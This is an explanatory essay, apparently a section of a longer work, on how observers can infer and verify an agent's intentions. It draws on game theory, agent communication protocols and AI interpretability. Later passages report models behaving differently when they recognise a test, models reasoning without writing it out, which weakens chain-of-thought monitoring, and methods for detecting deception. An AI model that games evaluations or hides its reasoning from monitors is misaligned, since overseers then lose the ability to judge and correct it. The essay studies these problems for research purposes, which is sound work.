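Ward and colleagues built their test on an earlier one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines intended actions and intended outcomes separately. An action is intended if the agent had an alternative and expected to do at least as well by this action as by any other. This excludes the jammed wheel. For outcomes, the definition first identifies the variables the agent is trying to affect, such as when Blue arrives, by much the same reasoning as above. The intended outcome for each variable is the best value the agent thinks that variable could take.

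The last step causes trouble when luck is involved. Suppose Red would gain even more if Blue broke down completely, which occasionally happens but which Red cannot influence. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, Red stops in the aisle intending Blue to break down, and does not intend Blue merely to be late. Ward and colleagues' test gives the opposite answer on both points, which seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed part of the difficulty themselves, remarking that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot, and that "intends" would be an odd word for it.

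The two definitions give the same result in a harder case from English law. Ashton (2021) applies the earlier definition to this case in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. The owner of an aircraft plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone aboard will die. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to the owner, the deaths −50, and the alternative, a shopping trip, 1. Planting the bomb is then worth 50. If the passengers were going to die anyway, planting the bomb would still be worth 50 and shopping would be worth −49, so the owner would still plant the bomb. Under both definitions, the deaths are therefore a side effect.

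This result depends on treating the explosion and the deaths as separate events. If the owner thinks of them as one event, "the plane blows up with everyone in it", then guaranteeing that event also guarantees the payout. Shopping is then worth 1 + 100 − 50 = 51, and the deaths are intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem where a man's body stops a runaway trolley before it hits five others. Whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him, but whether they intend his death depends on whether the model has separate variables for the collision and the death. An observer of Red would therefore need to know both what Red wants and how finely it separates events. Two observers who separate events differently could disagree about Red's intentions while agreeing on all the facts.

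Courts avoid part of this problem by also recognising oblique intent, which covers side effects that the person knew were virtually certain. Ashton's formal version counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition matters if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the deaths are then unlikely overall but certain if the owner gets the payout. Applying this standard doesn't require knowing how much the agent values the side effect, so it may be easier to use with a machine.

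### Testing a machine from outside

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test, which needs no access to the agent's beliefs or utility. An observer fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. For example, a warehouse supervisor could use a pallet to delay Blue and see whether Red still stops.

They tried this test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, this change shows that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies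 that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence also revealed what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

The behavioural test provably matches the original only if the agent makes the best choice under every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. This is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs.

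### What one slip does to tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, Red defects by leaving a shared aisle for Blue to clear. Red gets 5 instead of 3, and Blue gets 0. By Ward and colleagues' test, this harm to Blue is usually a side effect, because Red would still prefer 5 to 3 even if Blue were certain to get 0 anyway. A robot that punished only intended harm would not punish any ordinary defector. To protect itself, Blue needs to know whether Red chose to defect or did so by accident, which is closer to the question of oblique intent.

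The answer matters when the robots play many rounds, because Blue can then respond to a defection in the next one. The simplest such strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised (Geritz, 2011, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*), but it does badly against itself once players make mistakes.

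Suppose each robot has a small probability ε of making the opposite of the move it chose. If Red defects by accident, Blue copies the defection while Red goes back to cooperating. Red then copies Blue's defection, and they take turns defecting until another slip either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection.

The long-run result follows from a short argument. Red's move in round 2 is a copy of Blue's move in round 1, Blue's move in round 3 is a copy of Red's in round 2, and so on. The game therefore consists of two separate chains of copying, one starting from each robot's first move, and each copy goes wrong with probability ε. A chain that starts with cooperation is still at cooperation after n copies with probability

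1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ/2

This falls towards 1/2 however small ε is. Late in the game, each robot is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and the two moves are independent because they belong to different chains. All four outcomes have probability 1/4, so each robot averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. A smaller ε only delays the decline. If the robots slip 1% of the time, each chain loses half its initial bias towards cooperation in about 34 rounds.

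### How much to forgive

Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat deteriorates with any noise, however little, and that some unconditional generosity can repair it without inviting exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some probability g after the other player defects.

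The safe value of g depends on the payoffs. Suppose Blue uses this strategy and Red considers defecting once on purpose. Red gains 2 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3. With probability 1 − g, Blue retaliates in the next round while Red cooperates, and Red gets 0 instead of 3. The defection does not pay as long as

3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3

Red could also defect in every round, which would earn it an average of 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g. That is at most 3 if g is at most 1/2, so the limit of one third is stricter.

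At that limit, generosity restores nearly all of the lost cooperation. A robot that is due to retaliate has a one in three chance of forgiving instead, so a slip leads to two retaliations on average. If the robots slip 1% of the time, two generous robots average about 2.97 points per round.

Unlike random forgiveness, contrite tit-for-tat takes account of who started the quarrel by tracking each player's standing. Both players start in good standing. A player loses it by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only when a player in good standing defects against a player in bad standing. The strategy defects when this is justified and cooperates otherwise.

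If Red defects by accident, it loses its good standing. In the next round Blue defects, with justification, while Red cooperates and accepts the punishment. Both are then in good standing, and cooperation resumes after one retaliation instead of an average of two. Red can't profit from a deliberate defection either, because it gains 2 and then loses 3.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found that this strategy is much better than tit-for-tat at overcoming errors in carrying out a move, but vulnerable to errors in perception. The reason becomes clear if Red once mistakes Blue's cooperation for a defection:

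| Round | What happens | Red's record afterwards | Blue's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate, but Red registers a defection by Blue | Blue is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |
| 2 | Red defects and Blue cooperates | Both are in good standing | Red is in bad standing |
| 3 | Blue defects and Red cooperates | Blue is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |

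After round 3 the records are the same as after round 1, so the quarrel repeats until another error breaks it. Each robot follows the rules correctly and attributes every unjustified defection to the other. Contrition does not help because each robot's own record shows that it has done nothing wrong. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the human version, in which each side in a conflict thinks the other owes it an apology, and notes that formal theories of cooperation have usually assumed a shared history.

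Generous tit-for-tat does better here because it sometimes forgives no matter what its record contains. Which strategy is better also depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generosity is highly effective among players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition is even more effective among those that have.

### Disguised defection

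A partner that excuses accidents gives others a reason to fake them. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) points out that an apparent error may be a deliberate defection, made now and then to collect the higher payoff. Against generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability g, each deliberate defection gains 2 − 3(1 − g) = 3g − 1 points on average. The gain is zero at the one-third limit, but if Blue forgives half of all defections, Red gains an average of half a point each time it fakes an accident.

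Recognising intentions would relax this limit. Suppose Blue forgives every defection it judges accidental and punishes the rest, but mistakes a deliberate defection for an accident with probability m. Red's expected gain from a disguised defection is then 3m − 1. Blue can therefore forgive every genuine accident as long as m is below one third.

Researchers use evolutionary models to test whether such an ability would spread. In these models, players with different strategies meet repeatedly, and strategies that earn more become more common. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) lists several such studies by Han, Pereira and Santos. In one, *Intention recognition promotes the emergence of cooperation*, some players use their past rounds with a partner to estimate how likely that partner is to cooperate next. These players prevailed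 over the best-known strategies for the repeated game, including tit-for-tat, even with noise. A later study combined intention recognition with commitments, agreements that penalise whoever breaks them. Arranging a commitment reduces a player's earnings, so players did better by proposing one only when they were unsure of the partner's intention.

### When both players infer intentions

An agent that recognises intentions may do less well when its partner is doing the same. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that treats its partner's intention as hidden and its partner's move as noisy evidence of it. If the agent believes with probability p that the partner meant to cooperate, and then sees a defection, Bayes' rule gives

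P(meant to cooperate | defected) = pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

This exceeds one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε. With 10% noise, an agent that was 95% confident in its partner will put the probability of a slip at 68%, while one that was 85% confident will put it at 39%.

Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with a similar one that has no concept of intention and learns only from the moves. Each game lasted 5,000 rounds. Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better at most noise levels, although in shorter preliminary runs the two agents' scores were almost identical. Unlike the other agent, it also had the advantage of knowing the true error rate.

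When two of the intention-inferring agents played each other, they cooperated well at 5% noise, but between 10% and 15% noise, mutual cooperation fell to a quarter of rounds. The agents could still distinguish slips from hostility. At 15% noise, a run of slips by a cooperative partner would look forgivable 97% of the time, and a run of deliberate defections less than 3% of the time. Cooperation broke down because much of the hostility had become real. One agent retaliated after a few unlucky slips, and the other correctly recognised the retaliation as deliberate, lost trust, and deliberately retaliated in turn. At 10% noise, the agents had learned to expect cooperation to survive any one round with probability 0.91, and so to survive the five rounds they planned ahead with probability 0.61. At 15% noise, these probabilities were 0.76 and 0.26, which made hostility the better choice.

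This is strong evidence that accurate attribution is not enough for cooperation when each agent's judgement of the other changes what the other intends. The learning method may have partly caused the collapse, because it treats the partner's strategy as fixed. Mahadew and Shock suggest that agents able to forget old conflicts might recover.

### Slips and apologies in language models

Language models play noisily even without added noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared the play of six models with standard strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Departures from the nearest strategy ranged from 7% of rounds (Grok 4.20 and a Qwen3 model) to 21% (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano). This range includes the noise levels at which Mahadew and Shock's agents stopped cooperating, but the comparison is loose because a departure may be a deliberate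 move under some other strategy rather than a slip.

An agent that adapts quickly could do more damage when it mistakes an accident for intended harm. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that, in controlled experiments, language models detected an opponent's change of strategy and responded within a few rounds. Responding this quickly is useful when the opponent's strategy has really changed, but a single slip can look like the start of such a change.

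Language models, unlike tit-for-tat, can also apologise. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose its next move. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. An apology was therefore poor evidence either that the agent had done something wrong or that it was about to cooperate.

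In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of its opponent's penalty. After one side had defected, apologies with this compensation led to mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Claude and Mistral. Contrite tit-for-tat similarly accepts a penalty by cooperating while it is punished, but unlike an apologising agent, it always cooperates next. The experimenters assigned the earlier outcomes and did not introduce accidental moves, so these results cannot show whether the models would treat an accidental defection differently from a deliberate one.

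## Why an agent's stated goals are hard to verify

Blue can ask Red what Red wants, but Red will choose its answer knowing that Blue will act on it. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not directly change the sender's payoff, it does not bind the sender, and the receiver cannot check it.

### A promise to hunt stag

The game theorist Robert Aumann, using the same payoffs as the earlier table, argued in 1990 that a message does not help in the stag hunt, even though both robots would rather have the crate. If Red plans to go for the crate, it needs Blue there, so it wants Blue to expect Stag. If Red plans to carry small boxes, it still wants Blue to expect Stag, because it gets 8 when Blue goes to the crate and 7 when Blue carries boxes too. Red therefore sends "I will hunt stag" whatever it plans, and Blue learns nothing. Aumann concluded that even an agreement to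 hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) separates two properties that make a message credible. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to do what it said. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

| Red's message | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
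|---|---|---|
| "I'll be at dock 2", when the robots only need to meet | Yes | Yes |
| "I'll go for the crate", in the stag hunt | Yes | No |
| "I'll help clear the aisle", in the prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic about the stag hunt but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether Red chooses before or after it speaks. If Red has already chosen small boxes, its message can only be an attempt to profit from Blue's mistake. But if Red speaks first and expects Blue to believe it, going for the crate becomes Red's best choice.

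Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this on 162 people, mostly students, in Barcelona. In each pair, one person told the other in writing which action they intended to take. When the sender wrote the message before choosing, receivers who got a stag message hunted stag 94% of the time. Without messages, people chose stag only 35% of the time. One version of the game multiplied Aumann's payoffs by ten, which kept the threshold for trusting the sender at 7/8, or 87.5%. Senders in that version kept 79 of their 89 promises, or just under 89%, so receivers did slightly better by trusting them.

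The result changed when senders had to choose their action first and everyone knew it. Players then played stag after a stag message only 52% of the time, and Charness could not distinguish the results statistically from play without messages. In an earlier experiment that Charness describes, both players sent messages, and even when both announced stag, they played it only half the time. The figure was 96% in a similar game where hare paid the same whatever the partner did, so that a hare hunter had nothing to gain by lying.

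Aumann was evidently right that the motive to mislead matters, but wrong to conclude that the message is worthless between people. General honesty doesn't explain the difference, since 80% of senders in Charness's prisoner's dilemma promised to cooperate, yet 90% of all choices were defections. For robots, the more important finding may be that it matters whether senders choose their action before or after sending the message, because a planner that computes its route and its message together resembles the senders who had already chosen.

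### Why a vague answer can be more credible

Red might describe its goal instead of its next move. Farrell and Rabin discuss a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that is too hard for her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her answer. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when the two sides' interests differ only a little, as they often do, talk can still convey information if it is imprecise.

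Suppose the urgency of Blue's load is a number between 0 and 1, and Red considers every value equally likely. Red gives way more readily the more urgent it thinks the load is. Blue wants Red to think the load is 0.1 more urgent than it is, and dislikes errors above and below that target equally. Red then can't rely on exact reports, because Blue will add 0.1 to each report if Red believes them, and 0.2 if Red subtracts 0.1 to compensate.

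Blue can now say only "urgent", for values above 0.3, or "not urgent", for values below. Red responds to the average of the range it hears, which is 0.65 for "urgent" and 0.15 for "not urgent". If the true value is 0.25, Blue would like Red to believe it is 0.35. "Not urgent" misses this by 0.20 and "urgent" misses it by 0.30, so Blue truthfully says "not urgent".

The boundary has to be where Blue is indifferent between the two words. If Blue wants to exaggerate by b, the boundary a satisfies

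a + b = (1/2) × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], so a = 1/2 − 2b

At b = 0.1 the boundary is 0.3. It reaches zero at b = 1/4, and at that value or above, nothing Blue says about urgency is credible. So when two agents' interests differ slightly, a rough statement of a goal can deserve more trust than an exact one.

### Messages with defined meanings

In the 1990s researchers designed languages for communication between software agents, chiefly KQML and FIPA-ACL (named after a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents). Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, point out that these languages define what a message means as well as its format. In their example, someone who wants to avoid a visitor has a software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer if it has the time on record, but should not ask the visitor on behalf of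 the person avoiding them. A formal language has different messages for asking what an agent knows and asking it to find out, two requests that an agent may confuse in ordinary language.

FIPA defined its "inform" message by the sender's state of mind. Blue may inform Red of a proposition p, such as "the crate is in aisle 4", only under these conditions:

- Blue believes p.
- Blue does not believe that Red already has a view about p.
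- Blue intends Red to come to believe p.

In the standard's notation, the conditions on Blue's beliefs are

B_Blue p ∧ ¬B_Blue (Bif_Red p ∨ Uif_Red p)

where B means "believes", Bif_Red p means that Red believes either p or its opposite, and Uif_Red p means that Red is unsure but leans one way.

Red cannot check whether Blue meets these conditions, because it would receive the same message either way. If Red found aisle 4 empty, that would not prove Blue had violated them, since Blue may have been honestly mistaken.

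In 1998 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge asked what would make such a definition verifiable, meaning that an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. Even with Blue's source code, an observer could not check the FIPA conditions, because nobody has a general method for identifying the beliefs and intentions of an arbitrary program. One remedy is to define knowledge in terms of the program's states, so that Blue knows p if p is true in every situation that could have left its memory as it is now. Whether Blue knows what it asserts is then a mathematical question, though the answer may take too long to compute. This definition gives no comparable test of what Blue intends.

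Munindar Singh's *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) proposes defining a message's meaning by the public commitments it creates, without reference to private states. If Blue tells Red that it will lift the crate's north end at noon, Blue becomes the debtor and Red the creditor. Anyone who has a record of the messages and events can tell whether Blue kept the commitment, broke it, or was released from it by Red.

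Commitments can also solve this problem in the stag hunt if there is a penalty for breaking them. A Red that promises to hunt stag and then hunts hare gets at most 8 − f, where f is the penalty. If it says nothing and both robots carry small boxes, it gets 7. So when f is above 1, a Red that plans to hunt hare does better by saying nothing, which makes a promise to hunt stag informative.

Without knowing Blue's goal, Red loses the ability to predict what Blue will do in situations the agreement doesn't cover. Suppose the robots lift the crate at noon as agreed and then find the loading dock closed. If Blue wanted the crate delivered, it will help carry it to another dock, but if Blue only wanted to avoid the penalty, it will put its end down, because it has done everything it agreed to do. The record of commitments is the same in both cases, so Red can't use it to tell which will happen.

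More recent protocols record even less about goals. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, an agent publishes a "card" with its name, a description, its skills and instructions for connecting to it. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in 2024, connects models to outside tools. A tool's provider can mark it as read-only or destructive, but the specification warns against relying on these marks unless the provider is trustworthy. Neither protocol, as released, had a field for what an agent or its owner wanted. Agents that need to discuss goals do so in ordinary language, and Dignum and Dignum note that the receiver infers the meaning statistically. Dignum and Dignum want to bring back formal semantics. That would prevent misunderstandings like the one about the visitor, but an agent can lie just as easily in a formal language.

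### Acting for an observer

Blue could ignore what Red says and watch what Red does, since actions use up time and battery. But if Red knows that Blue is interpreting its behaviour, Red has a reason to act in whatever way leads Blue to the conclusion Red wants. This creates a feedback problem, because Blue's interpreting changes the behaviour it uses as evidence.

Sometimes the change helps both sides. In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly. A robot arm reaching for one of two neighbouring cups can make its goal legible by swinging out to one side early, although the direct path is shorter.

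Red can do something similar. It wants the charger behind the crate, which it can reach through aisle 4 or, a little more slowly, through aisle 5. Blue thinks that Red is equally likely to want the crate or the charger. It also expects a robot that wants the charger to use aisle 5 on 20% of trips, and a robot that wants the crate to use it on 1%. If Red takes aisle 5, Blue should conclude that it wants the charger with probability

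0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

If Red takes aisle 4, the figure is only 45%. The longer route uses more of Red's battery but saves Blue a wasted trip to the crate.

Red might instead want the crate for itself. It could enter aisle 5, wait for Blue to go elsewhere, and then double back. Until Red turns around, this disguised route is identical to the legible one. If robots that want the crate do this on 20% of trips, aisle 5 is equally likely under both goals, and the correct probability falls to 50%. Blue will still assign 95% if it keeps using its old model.

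Legible behaviour is self-signalling in Farrell and Rabin's sense, because Red wants Blue to draw the conclusion only if it is true. Where interests conflict, behaviour can still be reliable evidence of a goal if faking it would leave Red worse off. If Red would lose more by doubling back than it would gain by having the crate to itself, only a robot that wants the charger will choose aisle 5, so Blue can infer Red's goal from that choice. But Blue has to know those losses and gains, and the gains depend on the goal it is trying to infer.

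Developers have the same difficulty when they test language models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the evaluator wants. This can make the model look worse as well as better. Models that did a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about the evaluation itself, respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of the test helps explain the gap. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test helped rank the models even though its raw scores were inaccurate.

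### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it is about to mislead someone and then does so, that is strong evidence that it meant to. It is harder to know how much to conclude when the chain of thought mentions no such plan.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this difficulty in the context of testing lie detectors. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so the correct label depends on what the system believes and wants.

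An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. Biologists studying animals can usually assume that the animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, so a wrong guess about one can still fit the model's actions if the guess about the other is adjusted to match. The same ambiguity lets many rewards fit one pattern of behaviour. Chatbots add a further problem because their only actions are statements. A person who says that a safe is empty may then be caught opening it, but a model that only converses can contradict a statement only with another statement, and it may not be clear which one it believed.

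In one example from Smith and colleagues, a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent who had to report to the President after a security breach. Gemini assured the President that all the documents were safe. A standard honesty benchmark would count this as a lie. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the situation was real. The reply could come from either a goal of deceiving the user or a goal of writing the scene the user seems to have asked for.

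Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. With the benchmark's more theatrical prompts, inviting the model to stop roleplaying almost always worked. They conclude that Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its false statements about itself were honest.

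Smith and colleagues think attribution is possible despite these problems, and recommend changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to deceive its owner, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it stops when the owner is plainly sceptical, it may be taking the owner's beliefs into account, but if it carries on, a learned habit is more likely. The method also works on models, but the results are less certain because a model may treat the changed circumstances as another story.

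Some researchers considered written reasoning a sound source for labelling whether the models of 2025 were being deceptive, because the most sophisticated deception then known depended on models writing out their plans. But if researchers use no other source, they will label every unwritten deception as honest. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognising deceptive wording, and the test would never show that it missed the unwritten deception.

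Those cases have since become more concerning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Internal activity

A language model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. These exist whether or not the model writes anything down, so they might reveal a goal it has not stated. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The first copy received a higher reward when the reconstruction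 was better, which trained it to include information about the activation in its description. The reconstructions recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations.

Some of the descriptions reflect what the model is about to do. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted the edit back into activations, and added the result to the model's own activations. When the addition was strong enough, the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description reflected something guiding the model's choice, and it comes much closer to finding an intention than reading the finished poem would.

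The method can also detect things the model does not mention. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test. In most of them, the model itself almost never said so.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right but invent details, such as a king whom the text never mentioned. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but cannot check in the same way whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers instead tested whether the descriptions changed as they should. They mentioned suspicion of a test more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and less often when the tests were made more realistic. This is reasonable support for the method in general, but it does not confirm any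 particular description.

An agent's goal may also not be located in any single place inside it. Smith and colleagues use the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can rely on this tendency, even though the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks and may find each one by a separate search. A goal could likewise be a real pattern in Dennett's sense without the internal structure that Fodor required. A search of the activations could then miss a goal that is obvious from behaviour.

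Anthropic's interpretability team no longer mainly aims to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Lindsey says the team has moved towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

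These methods also require access to the model's internals. A developer can inspect its own model, but agents from different companies normally see only one another's messages and actions, unless they are programs that can read each other's code. Without such access, if Blue's developer inspects Blue and tells Red that Blue's goals are harmless, Red cannot check this claim either, and the developer may want Red to believe it even if it is false.

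## Beliefs about beliefs and the problem of where to stop

Suppose that Blue's developer has inspected Blue, that Red trusts the developer, and that Red now knows for certain that Blue wants the crate delivered. In the stag hunt, this still doesn't tell Red what Blue will do. Blue will go to the crate only if it is at least 7/8 sure that Red will go too, so Red also has to judge what Blue thinks Red wants. Blue has the same problem with Red, and each answer raises another question:

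- At the first order, Red has a belief about what Blue wants.
- At the second order, Red has a belief about what Blue believes Red wants.
- At the third order, Red has a belief about what Blue believes Red believes Blue wants.

Nothing in the game marks a level at which the robots should stop.

### Describing the whole hierarchy at once

In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi found a way to describe an endless hierarchy of beliefs with a short table. Harsanyi gave each agent a type, which specifies what the agent wants and how likely it considers each possible type of the other agent. Here is an example for the two robots:

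| Type | What it wants | What it believes about the other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | The crate, with the usual stag hunt payoffs | 90% Blue 1, 10% Blue 2 |
| Red 2 | Small boxes, whatever Blue does | 90% Blue 1, 10% Blue 2 |
| Blue 1 | The crate, with the usual stag hunt payoffs | 80% Red 1, 20% Red 2 |
| Blue 2 | Small boxes, whatever Red does | 50% Red 1, 50% Red 2 |

These four rows determine every level of the hierarchy. If Red is Red 1, it is 90% sure that Blue wants the crate. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that Blue is 80% sure that Red wants the crate, and a 10% chance that Blue is 50% sure.

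The second-order belief decides the outcome. Suppose the robots are Red 1 and Blue 1, so both want the crate. Red's 90% confidence in Blue is above the 7/8 threshold, but Blue's 80% confidence in Red is below it, so Blue carries small boxes. Red can work this out, so it carries small boxes too. If Blue 1 were 90% sure of Red, both could go to the crate.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that types can represent every hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs except those whose levels contradict one another. They collected all these types in a single universal type space. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends the method to agents who have beliefs only up to some finite level. Types can represent these hierarchies too, but no single type space contains all the others.

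Types make it possible to write the hierarchy down, but they don't explain how Red would get the right probabilities. Anyone who fills in such a table also sets the robots' beliefs at the hundredth level, probably without having thought about them. That would be harmless if beliefs at such high levels never affected what agents do.

### Common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a barbecue where two diners have sauce on their faces and nobody can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces.

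Both messy diners already knew what the cook announced, because each could see the other, but neither knew that the other knew it. Each thought, "If I am clean, the other messy diner sees only clean faces." After the announcement, a diner who saw only clean faces would reach for a napkin at the first ring. When nobody did, each messy diner realised that the other must have seen sauce on somebody, and both wiped their faces at the second ring.

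Agents can have common knowledge without thinking through infinitely many levels. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full account of it in 1969, treated the levels as a chain of implications. If an event is public, and everyone knows that everyone can draw the same conclusion from it, all the levels follow. A loudspeaker announcement in the warehouse might work this way for Red and Blue. Private messages that sometimes get lost are much less useful for creating common knowledge.

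### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the electronic mail game, in which two agents can know a fact to any finite number of levels and still be unable to act on it together. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, works through a version with simple payoffs. Applied to the robots, it starts with a loading dock that is equally likely to be open or closed. Only Red finds out which, and each robot then chooses between the crate and small boxes:

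- Small boxes pay 0 whatever happens.
- The crate pays 1 to each robot if the dock is open and both go to the crate.
- The crate pays −2 to any robot that goes to it alone or when the dock is closed.

If the dock is open, Red's radio automatically sends Blue a message. Blue's radio then confirms it, Red's radio confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically, until a message gets lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost. When the exchange ends, each robot sees only how many messages its own radio sent.

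| Sent by Red | Sent by Blue | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The dock is closed | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | Red's first message got lost | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | Blue's first reply got lost | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1 | Red's second message got lost | 4.05% |

The table continues without end. If it were common knowledge that the dock was open, both robots going to the crate would be an equilibrium, but with these radios they never go.

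When the dock is closed, Red carries small boxes. If Blue has sent nothing, the probability that the dock is closed is 50/55, or 10/11. The crate is then worth at most

(10/11)(−2) + (1/11)(1) = −19/11

to Blue, so Blue carries small boxes too.

Now suppose that Red has sent one message and received no reply. Its message got lost with probability 10/19, and Blue's reply got lost with probability 9/19. If Red's message got lost, Blue has sent nothing and will carry small boxes. Even if Blue were certain to come otherwise, the crate would be worth only

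(10/19)(−2) + (9/19)(1) = −11/19

to Red, so Red carries small boxes. A Blue that has sent one message and heard nothing more faces the same odds about Red, and makes the same choice. The argument then applies to a Red that has sent two messages, and so on for any number.

A more reliable radio doesn't help. If ε is the chance of losing a message, a robot that hears nothing back should put the probability that its last message was lost at 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half. The crate is worth the risk only if the other robot is more than two-thirds likely to come.

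The penalty for going alone matters. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, the crate could be worth 4/19 to Red after one message, and the robots could coordinate. But with the original penalty, there is what *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls a "sharp discontinuity" between common knowledge and any finite number of levels.

### The coordinated attack problem

The electronic mail game adds probabilities and payoffs to an older puzzle from computer science. In that puzzle, two generals on separate hilltops can defeat the enemy in the valley only if they attack together, and their messengers have to cross the enemy camp. Neither general will attack without believing that the other will.

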